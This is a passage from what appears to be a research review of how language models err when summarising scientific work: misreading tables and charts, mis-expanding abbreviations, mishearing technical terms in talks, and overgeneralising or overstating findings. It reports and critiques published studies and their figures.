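| Identify bold text | 33 | 53 | 99 |
| Identify colours | 41 | 59 | 98 |
| Count benzene rings | 22 | 75 | 95 |

The best models were good at comparisons but unreliable at sums and averages. They also had difficulty with bold text, which many papers use to mark the best result in a column. A model that misses the bold has to compare the numbers itself and know whether higher or lower is better.

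When the models had to convert drawings of molecules into a standard text notation, their scores ranged from 12 to 53. The drawings also made it harder for the models to reproduce the rest of the table, even when they appeared only in the surrounding material.

Zhou and colleagues also included questions about rows or columns that did not exist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 97% of them correctly and Llama 3.2 handled 66%. These scores are much higher than most models got on questions about nonexistent items in charts, perhaps because a model can check a heading more easily than a coloured line. All these results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers had removed some of the easier questions.

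### Errors in written descriptions

In 2021, Moosavi and colleagues split machine-written descriptions of tables into single statements, which they sorted into four classes. The examples refer to the ellipsis table above.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Matches a statement in the human description | CADec did best on verb phrases. |
| Extra | Correct, but missing from the human description | s-hier-to-2.tied beat the baseline on both tests. |
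| Incorrect | About the table, but false | s-hier-to-2.tied beat concat on both tests. |
| Hallucinated | Irrelevant to the table | CADec is easy to install. |

The incorrect statements are also hallucinations in the usual sense of the word. BART made a mistake like the third example when it wrote that s-hier-to-2.tied performed "slightly better than concat" on both tests, although concat led by about 10 points on each.

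The human descriptions came from the papers, but the annotators excluded sentences that the table and caption could not support, such as an author's explanation for a result.

Moosavi and colleagues checked descriptions of 58 tables by BART and T5-large, two small language models they had fine-tuned on tables as text. At best, 40% of the statements were correct and 20% were hallucinated (irrelevant to the table), which leaves about 40% incorrect. These rates are too old to indicate much about current models, but they show that a model can misrepresent a table even when it receives the table as text, and that false claims about a table's contents can be more common than irrelevant ones.

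By 2024, invented numbers were much rarer. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024) studied summaries of 1,000 American companies' annual reports. Each model received the management's discussion of the year's results, which runs to about 17,000 words and contains many tables. Claude 2 and GPT-4 hallucinated numbers about 5% of the time. The researchers classified these errors by hand. One kind was "context mismatch", in which the model fails to connect a number with the right description. For example, a summary might give a company's revenue as its profit, much as a model reading a table might take a value from the wrong row.

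The models also used few numbers from the tables. Numbers that appeared only in tables made up 62% of the numbers in the reports given to Claude 2.0, but only 8% of those in its summaries. The share in GPT-4's summaries was 5%. A model's error rate for numbers can therefore be low partly because it takes most of them from the prose, where their meaning is clear from the surrounding sentence.

Nearly a quarter of the numbers in Claude 2.0's summaries were not in the report, compared with 8% for GPT-4. Many of these were legitimate, because the models rounded figures and calculated differences. A check that only searches the source for each number would flag these as errors but miss numbers that appear in the report and are used in the wrong context.

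### The same data as a table and as a chart

*Format Matters* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, November 2025) compared how 12 open models handle tables and charts. Each model received a scientific claim with either a table or a chart of the same data, and had to classify the claim as supported or refuted by that evidence.

The first collection, SciTabAlign+, has 162 claims that describe 70 tables, taken from computer science papers. The researchers drew each table as four kinds of chart, and each score below is the average across the four. The second, ChartMimic+, starts from 76 existing charts. For each chart, annotators checked the underlying table and wrote one supported claim and one refuted claim.

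The scores are macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the two labels and runs from 0 to 100. A model that gives every claim the same label scores about 33 if the labels are balanced.

| Model | SciTabAlign+: table | SciTabAlign+: chart | ChartMimic+: table | ChartMimic+: chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 86.2 | 67.6 | 93.0 | 86.7 |
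| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53.6 | 39.9 | 73.6 | 59.0 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| InternVL3-14B | 81.1 | 62.4 | 89.8 | 82.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 70.4 | 55.7 | 90.4 | 80.0 |
| InternVL3-1B | 32.6 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 68.8 | 52.5 | 71.5 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 56.7 | 33.4 | 61.4 | 33.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B | 49.8 | 38.1 | 60.0 | 35.2 |
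| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 57.6 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 48.1 |

Eleven of the 12 models did better with tables in each collection. The exceptions were LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, which scored almost the same on both formats in SciTabAlign+, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which did better with charts in ChartMimic+. Two master's students in computer science handled both formats about equally well, scoring 94.0 with tables and 96.0 with charts on 50 samples from SciTabAlign+.

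The gap varies widely between collections. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it was 18 points in SciTabAlign+ but only 2 in ChartMimic+. A program generated the SciTabAlign+ charts from tables that were never meant to be plotted, and the claims were originally about tables. The ChartMimic+ charts were designed as charts by people. This may explain some of the difference, though the claims differed too. The lowest chart scores probably do not reflect misreading. LLaVA-v1.6-34B scored 33.3, which is what a model would get by ignoring the chart and always giving the same answer.

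The comparison between tables and charts is also confounded, because Ho and colleagues supplied the tables as text and the charts as images. Models might have done worse with images of the same tables, in which case part of the gap would be due to the type of input.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether models read tables better as text or as images. Zhou and colleagues found that InternVL3-78B answered questions about chemistry tables better from text than from images, and best when it had both. Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuned model did slightly better with images (85.5%) than with text (83.4%), but they had trained it on table images.

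The condition that combines a chart with its table is the most useful for someone preparing material for a model. All 12 models did better with both than with the chart alone. On SciTabAlign+, InternVL3-38B's score rose from 64.7 with a basic bar chart to 88.8 when the researchers added the table.

### What happens inside the models

A model could do worse with charts because it fails to extract the information, or because it extracts it but fails to use it. Kumar, Ho and colleagues tried to distinguish these two causes in *Encoded but Not Routed* (June 2026). They examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-8B in four steps, using the claims from SciTabAlign+.

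1. **Look for the answer inside the model.** At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from a hidden state *h* whether the claim was supported. The probe calculates *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *w* and *b* are learned and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains information related to the answer.

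2. **Compare two places.** One set of probes used the average of the hidden states across the whole input. Another used only the last token, from which the model begins its reply. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random supported claim above a random refuted one, where 50% is guessing. For bar charts in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the average gave 88.9% and the last token 72.2%. For tables, the last token gave 83.4%. The information about charts seemed to be present in the model but weaker where it was needed.

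3. **Compare the probe with the model's answers.** On bar charts, the probe on InternVL3-8B's averaged states was right 82.7% of the time, while the model itself was right 56.2% of the time. The probes beat all three models on every kind of chart, but not on tables.

4. **Measure attention to the image.** The researchers divided the share of the last token's attention that went to the image by the image's share of all tokens. A value of 1 means that the image gets attention in proportion to its size. In the final layer, the Qwen models had values of only 0.04 to 0.11. InternVL3-8B stayed near 0.93 through most of its layers but still answered poorly.

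Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models encode the chart but fail to pass the information on to the answer. In their account, the Qwen models largely bypass the image when they answer, whereas InternVL3-8B attends to it without using it.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The study used only 162 claims, and the researchers picked the best layer using the same claims they reported scores on, which makes the probes look better than they are. However, the advantage of the averaged states on charts held at every layer.

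Another weakness is that each probe was trained on 161 labelled claims, while the model was given none. The claims cover only 70 tables, so the training set often included other claims about the chart being tested. A probe might have learned to recognise a chart and guess from the labels of its other claims. Probes given only the claim's text did much worse, at 58–67%, but this control cannot rule out a shortcut that depends on recognising the image.

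The measurements are also correlational. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and low attention to the chart in the final layer does not prove that the model ignored it, since earlier layers may already have copied the relevant information to other positions. Niu and colleagues provided stronger causal evidence in their bar chart experiments by changing the model's internal state and observing the effect on its answer.

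Kumar and colleagues tried one intervention, making the models describe the bar chart before judging the claim. InternVL3-8B improved, as one would expect if it had read the chart but not used it, but only by about six correct answers out of 162. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got about eight fewer right, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about 33 fewer. The researchers suggest that the Qwen models had attended too little to the chart to describe it reliably.

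## How models get technical terms and abbreviations wrong

A summary can copy every number in a table correctly and still be wrong about what the researchers measured, because the model has confused a technical term. There are four ways this can happen:

| Failure | The source has | The output has |
|---|---|---|
| Mishearing or misreading the term | "fugacity" | "GASB" |
| Expanding an abbreviation wrongly | "BVI", for blade–vortex interaction | "Boundary Value Problem" |
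| Defining the term wrongly | "tall relative", an influential patron | a relative of great height |
| Substituting a near-synonym | "precision" | "accuracy" |

The last example is invented, but "precision" and "accuracy" do have different technical meanings. Suppose 10 of 100 samples are contaminated, and a test flags five samples, all of them contaminated. Its precision, the share of flagged samples that are contaminated, is 100%. Its accuracy, the share of all samples it classifies correctly, is 95%. "GASB" looks out of place in a summary, but "accuracy" reads naturally, so a reader has no reason to check it.

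Very little of the evidence on these errors comes from summaries. Most studies of talks measure transcription, and most studies of definitions and abbreviations use questions or matching tasks. *Stan* (Furst and Venkateshwaran, 2026) has the closest link to summarising. It describes a course assistant for chemical engineering students that transcribes lectures and then summarises the transcripts, but its evidence on terms consists mainly of examples from the transcripts.

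### Wrongly expanded abbreviations

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built a system that answered questions using the text of scientific papers, and had the papers' authors judge its answers. One question concerned "BVI noise". BVI stands for blade–vortex interaction, which occurs in a helicopter when a rotor blade meets the swirl of air left by an earlier blade. The force on the blade changes suddenly and makes a slapping sound.

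The system expanded BVI as the mathematical term "Boundary Value Problem". It then discussed monopole terms, although this kind of noise relates to dipole terms. A monopole pushes air outwards in all directions, like a pulsing balloon, while a dipole pushes air back and forth, as a fluctuating force on a blade does. The answer described the wrong physics, but it was internally consistent and might have convinced a non-expert.

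Martin-Boyle and colleagues present this as one error spreading through an answer. This is plausible because a model's later words depend on the ones it has already written. But nothing about boundary value problems implies monopoles, so the model may have made two separate mistakes.

The expansion "Boundary Value Problem" does not match the abbreviation BVI, because its initials are BVP. A program that compared initials would catch this error, but it would accept a wrong expansion with the right initials, such as "British Virgin Islands".

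The system's design may have contributed to the error. It retrieved up to 60 sentences related to the question from the papers and gave only those to the language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Papers usually spell out an abbreviation only at its first use, so the model may never have received the sentence that explained BVI. A model given the whole paper to summarise would receive that sentence.

The best evidence on error rates comes from tests of abbreviations alone. *LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) used GLADIS, a collection in which a system must choose the long form of an abbreviation from about 200 candidates on average. The table gives the percentage of correct choices by the paper's system, with Qwen3-30B as the language model, and by a rule that always picks the most popular long form.

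| Type of text | Qwen3-30B | Most popular long form |
|---|---|---|
| General | 80.1 | 53.2 |
| Biomedical | 61.5 | 54.0 |
| Scientific | 45.5 | 12.3 |

The most common expansion of an abbreviation is right about half the time in general and biomedical text but only one time in eight in scientific text, probably because different fields reuse the same letters. A model that defaults to the most common expansion will therefore do badly with scientific papers. However, the task is harder than summarising in some ways, because the candidate expansions came without descriptions and an earlier stage cut the list to ten, which could remove the right answer before the language model saw it.

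Models are much better at noticing abbreviations than at expanding them. *ACE-ICD* (2025) tested this as part of work on assigning diagnosis codes to medical records. A model with 1 billion parameters found 84.5% of the abbreviations but had an expansion accuracy of 18.8%. A model with 70 billion parameters found 90.5% and had an expansion accuracy of 60.8%. Allowing small differences in wording raised accuracy by at most four percentage points.

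These results support the VISTA prompt's rule that a summary should keep technical terms exactly as they appear, because a model that copies "BVI" cannot expand it wrongly.

### Wrong definitions and near-synonyms

A model may not know a term that is newer than its training data. *NewTerm* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on words and meanings that dictionaries added in 2022 and 2023. The models answered multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, first without a definition of the new term and then with one. With the definition, average accuracy rose from 58% to 87% for the 2022 terms and from 66% to 88% for the 2023 terms.

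Newer training data helped only slightly. On the 2022 terms, a version of GPT-4 with data up to September 2021 scored 66.6% without definitions, and a version with data up to December 2023 scored 69.2%. Rare words may appear too seldom in the newer data for a model to learn them.

Deng and colleagues also examined 135 wrong answers by ChatGPT and found three main causes. Sometimes the model ignored the new term and answered from the rest of the sentence. Sometimes it misinterpreted the term, as when it took "tall relative" literally. In other cases it chose an older word, such as "blind" where the right answer was "Ziziphian", a new word for being unable to see the goodness in others. In a summary, this last error would replace a paper's new term with a familiar one that means something else.

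These models are all old now, and Deng and colleagues tested them on general vocabulary chosen to be hard to guess from spelling. A paper that introduces a term usually defines it, so summarising that paper is closer to the test in which the models were given a definition. The risk of error is probably greater for ordinary words with a special meaning that people in the field know and papers rarely explain, such as "attention" in machine learning.

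Models also supply definitions from memory when the source contains none. Furst and Venkateshwaran's assistant answers students' questions using the index of their textbook. For a question about fugacity, its language model, Llama 3.1 8B, received five index entries with page numbers and section titles, but none of the textbook's explanations. It described fugacity as how strongly a component tends to leave a system or to be "driven out of equilibrium". The first part is the usual informal description, but the second is misleading because differences in fugacity drive a system towards equilibrium. The index entries support neither part, although the answer's page references make it look well sourced.

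Models can also get symbols wrong. In one answer that Martin-Boyle and colleagues examined, the system wrote *p*ₓ where the paper had *p*ₐ(*x*, *t*). The surrounding explanation was broadly accurate, but the equation was wrong.

### Misheard terms in talks

Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate. If a program replaces *S* words, leaves out *D* and adds *I* that nobody spoke, and the speaker said *N* words,

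word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Word error rate treats every word equally, so a transcript can score well while getting most of its technical terms wrong. Sinhamahapatra and Niehues (2025), in *Do Slides Help?*, therefore counted technical terms separately. They used two sets of five talks from a 2022 computational linguistics conference, each set about an hour long. They counted a word as domain-specific if it did not occur in a large collection of TED talks. The table compares the word error rate with the percentage of domain-specific words that each model missed or got wrong.

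| Model | Set 1: all words | Set 1: domain words | Set 2: all words | Set 2: domain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 8.8 | 24.6 | 13.5 | 45.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 7.0 | 26.7 | 18.6 | 45.7 |
| SALMONN | 17.4 | 38.4 | 20.3 | 58.0 |

In one talk, "Kinyarwanda", the language of Rwanda, became "Kenya Rwandan", and "KinyaBERT", a language model for it, became "Kenya-Birth". The second set contains only 115 different domain words, spoken 276 times in all, so a few repeated names can change the rate considerably.

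*LaSR* (2026) uses a larger sample of 2,000 clips from science lectures, documentaries and similar videos. A newer version of Whisper had a word error rate of 4.5% but got 16.9% of the rare terms wrong. The researchers defined a rare term as a word that occurs fewer than ten times in GigaSpeech, a collection of over 10,000 hours of transcribed speech. The error rate was 8.4% for terms that occur there one to nine times and 30.6% for terms that do not occur there at all.

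The rates are higher in *S3-Bench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests voice assistants on 1,980 written scientific questions converted to synthetic speech. Kimi-Audio, the best downloadable model, had an "entity error rate" of 36.2%, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, which is available only as an online service, had 33.9%. This rate is the share of rare terms that a model transcribed wrongly, not the share of questions it answered wrongly.

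Results from these questions are also a poor guide to ordinary talks. Whisper got 44.4% of the rare terms wrong in the questions, compared with 16.9% in *LaSR*'s real recordings, although both studies used the same definition of a rare term. The difference could come from the choice of terms, the synthetic voices or both.

A model's error rate on abbreviations can depend heavily on whether formatting is scored. Liu and colleagues' strict measure counts "MRNA" as an error for "mRNA", while their loose measure ignores capitals and spaces. On real recordings from YouTube, Whisper's error rate was 24.1% by the strict measure but only 2.6% by the loose one, because most of its errors were in capitals or spaces.

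A list of expected terms can reduce these errors. In Furst and Venkateshwaran's first transcripts, Whisper consistently wrote "fugacity" as "GASB", and the Antoine equation became the "Anaconda equation". After they put key thermodynamic terms in Whisper's prompt, it recognised "fugacity" correctly throughout, though it still sometimes garbled "Peng-Robinson", the name of another equation. In *LaSR*, giving the model Fun-Audio-Chat a list of 1,000 terms lowered its error rate on rare terms from 20.4% to 15.4%. However, each list was certain to contain the right term, and a list prepared before a talk may not contain it.

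### What slides add

Slides often show the terms that a speech recogniser mishears. Sinhamahapatra and Niehues took one video frame from each stretch of speech, used LLaVA to extract the text, removed common words and put the rest in the recogniser's prompt. The extracted text contained 81 of the 130 different domain words spoken in the first set, but only 60 of the 115 in the second. Those 60 words were spoken 180 times. Phi-4-multimodal missed 85 of these occurrences without the extracted words in its prompt and 70 with them.

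Fine-tuning Phi-4-multimodal on speech paired with images of slides lowered its error rate on domain words from 26.7% to 16.5% in the first set and from 45.7% to 35.1% in the second. Fine-tuning without slides lowered the second figure to 40.2%, so the slides account for about half of that improvement. These percentages come from the raw counts for all domain words. Several of the paper's published rates with slides appear to cover only words that LLaVA had found on a slide, which makes the gains look larger.

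Extra words can also increase errors. When the slide text came from a conventional OCR program, SALMONN's word error rate on the second set rose from 20.3% to 29.0%.

Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, tested models that take both sound and images. One of their test sets has 60 clips from talks on chemistry, medicine, biology and AI, with 200 specialist names and terms. The strongest model, Qwen3-Omni, missed 41.1% of these when given only the sound and 24.8% when also given the slide. Hu and colleagues chose terms that were both spoken and shown on the slide, so slides would help less in an ordinary talk.

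The same study found that models given slides sometimes wrote out words that nobody had spoken. Hu and colleagues flagged a clip if the transcript contained at least one word that was on the slide but not in the speech. They tested four models on 3,053 clips from a collection of online conference videos called SlideSpeech:

| Model | Clips flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 63.3 |
| Megrez-Omni | 44.9 |
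| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 12.9 |

Some of these cases may be coincidences. If a model wrongly transcribes "model" as "models" and "models" is on the slide, the clip is flagged even if the slide had no influence. The lower rates are therefore hard to interpret without a matching figure for sound alone. However, MiniCPM-o-2.6 clearly did copy from slides. Its word error rate rose from 18.7% with sound alone to 210.4% with slides, and a rate that far above 100% is possible only if a model adds many words.

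Copying text from slides can improve a model's score for recognising terms. On synthetic English speech with matching slides, Qwen3-Omni's share of missed terms fell from 15.5% to 12.1% when it received the slides, but its word error rate rose from 9% to 101%. A model that writes out the whole slide will include most of the terms on it, whether or not it recognised them in the speech.

Hu and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to write down the slide's text first and then transcribe the speech. The training rewarded accurate slide text, an accurate transcript and the correct use of terms that appeared in both. On the 60 difficult clips, their version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B missed 15.4% of the terms, while the original model missed 35.2% when given the slides. On SlideSpeech, their version had a word error rate of 10.3%, compared with 11.8% for the original using sound alone. A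 smaller version also performed well when the researchers paired the speech with the wrong slides.

Slide text that the speaker never said is not necessarily a hallucination when it appears in a summary of a talk, because the slides are part of the source. It is an error if the summary presents the text as something the speaker said, or if the copied text leaves too little room for what the speaker did say.

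### Whether a model recovers from a misheard term

A misheard term does not always lead to a wrong answer. In *S3-Bench*, the language model Qwen3-8B worked from Whisper's transcripts, without access to the audio. Whisper got 44% of the rare terms wrong, but Qwen3-8B still answered 63% of the terminology questions correctly, slightly more than any of the eight downloadable speech models. The rest of the question often provides enough context to work out a garbled word, and the options in multiple-choice questions also help.

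Liu and colleagues also conclude that models often recover the underlying concept from context. They base this on finding only a weak correlation (0.39), across seven models, between accuracy in transcribing the questions and how often the open-ended answers mentioned a relevant term. Seven models are too few to establish this, and an answer passed if it contained any one keyword from a list that included words from the question. A model could pass by repeating a word it had heard correctly, without understanding the one it misheard.

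Inferring what a garbled term refers to is also less useful in a summary, where the term itself has to be right. A model may work out that "Kenya-Birth" is a language model and describe it well, but a reader could not find the system under that name. Some errors leave a plausible phrase, with no sign that it needs correcting. The University of Delaware's lecture-recording system, for example, turned "keeping your protons" into "keeping your protein". A checker that compares the summary with this transcript will count "protein" as consistent with the source.

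The recording system gives each word a confidence score. In the examples that Furst and Venkateshwaran examined, garbled words scored between 0.32 and 0.67, while correct technical terms scored at least 0.88. The plain-text transcript omits these scores, so a model that receives only the text cannot identify the doubtful words.

Transcription errors may also cause omissions. In a lecture on entropy, both the university's system and Whisper garbled "Gibbs and Helmholtz free energies", writing "compulse" for "Helmholtz". Llama's published summary of that lecture covers entropy and spontaneous processes but mentions neither kind of free energy. The model may have left them out because the lecturer mentioned them only in passing or because the garbled phrase made no sense, and a check for hallucinations would not catch the omission in either case.

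## Errors that arise while the summary is being composed

A model can read every number and term correctly and still write a false summary if it leaves out necessary details or connects facts incorrectly. Suppose a paper reports that Method A scored 2.7 points more than Method B on 200 short English texts. A summary might omit the test conditions and say "Method A is more accurate than Method B", or add an unreported cause by saying "Method A scored higher because it had more training data". A model may also repeat the paper's description of a figure without checking it against the figure.

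A model can reach the right conclusion and then fail to state it. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested models on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The share of answers with a clear statement rose to 95% when Zyskind assembled them in a fixed form from the model's judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited. The task was to describe the state of research on a question, not to summarise one paper, but most of these failures must have arisen in the writing.

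### Dropped qualifiers

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, April 2025) is the largest study of this problem in scientific summaries. It covers 4,900 summaries by 10 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles. The inputs were text, so misread figures cannot explain the errors.

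The researchers looked for three ways in which a summary can make a result broader:

| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specified group or comparison to a general rule | In patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin | Enoxaparin prevents clots better than aspirin after these operations |
| From past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more premature heartbeats | Drinking it does not significantly increase them |
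| From description to recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet | Doctors should consider the diet as a preferred approach |

Two researchers coded a text as "generalised" if its results included at least one broad claim of these kinds, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

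Peters and Chin-Yee then subtracted the number of generalised originals from the number of generalised summaries. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalised, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, which gives an overgeneralisation rate of 45%. The table shows this rate for three prompts: a simple request, one that told the model to work step by step, and one that told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

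| Model | Simple | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

The study's headline range of 26–73% covers the first three models. Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the summaries of abstracts, it raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might cause it, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this.

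They also compared the 600 article summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with expert summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 3.06 to 7.70). The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of summaries with such a conclusion. If 20% of the human summaries had one, about 55% of the models' summaries would, which is less than three times as many. The paper and the news coverage nonetheless describe the result as "nearly five times more likely". Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* also applies the result to all 4,900 summaries and to Llama, which was not part of the comparison with human summaries.

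Some of these changes matter much more than others. One trial found that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, which leaves out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a claim about safety that is not in the trial's quoted conclusion. But Peters and Chin-Yee also counted a change from "surgery was associated with" fewer cancers to "surgery is associated with" fewer cancers, which many readers would accept as ordinary summary style. They did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims, so their rates do not measure how often summaries are seriously misleading.

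### Overstatement in newer models

No study seems to have directly replicated this work on newer models, but several studies from 2026 measured similar errors. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change how certain a finding sounds. They had models rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings as news, then used GPT-5.4-mini as a judge to compare how certain each original and its rewrite sounded.

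| Model | Certainty changed | Certainty increased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% |

GPT-5.4 weakened about twice as many findings as it strengthened, while the other two models mostly strengthened them. News style accounts for part of this, but by the same measure, human-written news about the same findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases. The human raters who checked the judge often disagreed with each other, although the judge matched their average rating better than a typical rater did.

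In a test closer to ordinary summarising, five smaller models summarised, paraphrased or rewrote 500 abstracts. Among the claims that the judge could match to the original, the models changed the certainty of 15–25%, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues had not fully checked this version of the judge against human judgements.

Two of Belem and colleagues' results conflict with the advice that follows from Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output least random, because it lowered the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7. In Belem and colleagues' tests, a temperature of 0 made changes in certainty more common. Asking for care backfired in the 2025 study but helped in Belem and colleagues' tests, where instructions to preserve the meaning,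 add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty cut the average rate of changes in news rewriting from 64% to 42%. Both sets of results could be right, because Peters and Chin-Yee measured the breadth of conclusions while Belem and colleagues measured changes in certainty. Neither a low temperature nor a general request for accuracy is a dependable safeguard.

Overstatement is also common when models combine several papers. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) checked the main conclusions of research reports against the full text of the documents cited. On one set of questions about AI research, a model judge found material overstatement in about 27% of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% by Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% by Gemini Deep Research. One report claimed that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that the cited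 papers show it only reduces. A human annotator agreed with 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement, so the true rates may be lower.

The models overstated conclusions partly because they had not read the documents they cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of its cited documents and relied on search results for the rest. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full documents and instructed it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. Either measure alone had a much smaller effect. Both are easy to do when summarising a single paper.

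Some tests find very few errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer with no hallucinations or distortions in 75 instances. If those instances were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. A specific question also leaves a model fewer choices than an open request for a summary, which may explain the much better result. The models did leave information out, with 68 omissions in Gemini 2.5 Pro's long answers.

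Models may overstate findings because they treat broad wording as a sign of good evidence. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed research conclusions to 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Laypeople rated unqualified statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. The models were not asked to write summaries, so the study cannot show that these ratings affect what the models write.

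### Added causes and trade-offs

A summary can also misstate how the parts of an argument fit together. *What Is That Talk About?*, which introduced the VISTA collection of conference talks, examines summaries of one randomly chosen talk about kernel tests. These statistical tests can check, for example, whether two samples come from the same distribution.

The summaries got a technical point about data splitting wrong. Researchers tune a kernel test's settings to make real differences easier to detect. If they tune and test on the same data, the tuning affects the result and makes the null distribution, the range of results that chance alone would produce, hard to calculate. They therefore usually tune on one part of the data and test on the rest. This makes the null distribution tractable but leaves less data for the test, which lowers its power, the chance of detecting a real difference.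 The talk presents a method that uses all the data for both tuning and testing and adjusts the test for the resulting dependence.

Three models summarised the talk. The third, Plan-mPlug-Owl3, is a version of mPLUG-Owl3 that first writes a list of questions for its summary to answer.

| Model | What the summary says about splitting | The VISTA paper's objection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | It "helps control test thresholds" | Splitting does not explicitly control thresholds |
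| mPLUG-Owl3 | It "ensures a reliable null distribution" | The distribution is tractable, not necessarily more reliable |
| Plan-mPlug-Owl3 | It involves "trading off test power for a tractable null distribution" | The trade-off is false |

The objection to mPLUG-Owl3 is sound, because "reliable" adds a quality that is not in the talk's abstract. The other two objections are debatable. Statisticians calculate a test's threshold from its null distribution, so GPT-o1's wording is loose but close. According to the abstract, splitting makes the distribution tractable but reduces power, which most people would call a trade-off. The case shows that these errors can be small and hard for even specialists to agree on. A word such as "ensures" or "trading off" can turn two facts that the source puts side by side into a claim about cause or purpose.

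The same paper reports that models hallucinated more when they had to change a summary's length or reading level. To prompt these changes, the researchers told GPT-o1 to rewrite its own summaries and, for Plan-mPlug-Owl3, edited or deleted the questions in its plan.

Simplifying produced the clearest error. Plan-mPlug-Owl3's original summary correctly said that the new method "addresses dependencies introduced by learning", but the simplified version said that it works by "eliminating" them. This is false, because the abstract says that the method calibrates the test in the presence of this dependence. Shortening GPT-o1's summary removed a qualifier, so the statement that splitting "helps control" thresholds became a statement that it "controls" them.

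These examples are plausible, but they are weak evidence that such constraints increase hallucination in general, because they all come from the same talk and the researchers did not count hallucinations across their test set. When they told Plan-mPlug-Owl3 to write for experts, its summary of this talk did not change. They did measure how many two-word sequences the summaries shared with the abstracts. GPT-o1's score fell from 5.7 to 4.3 when it simplified its summaries and to 3.2 when it had to shorten them by 30%. But any rewording lowers this score, whether or not it introduces an error.

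### Captions drawn from the surrounding text

A model that receives the paragraphs discussing a figure can write a good caption with little or no help from the image.

In *Summaries as Captions*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied where the words in captions come from, using line charts from SciCap, a research project that collects figures and captions from scientific papers. They matched each caption word with words of similar meaning elsewhere in the paper, ignoring common words such as "the".

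| Text searched | Caption words matched |
|---|---|
| Paragraph that mentions the figure, plus text in the figure | 76.7% |
| Paragraph that mentions the figure | 75.2% |
| Random paragraph from the same paper | 44.4% |
| Text in the figure | 34.8% |

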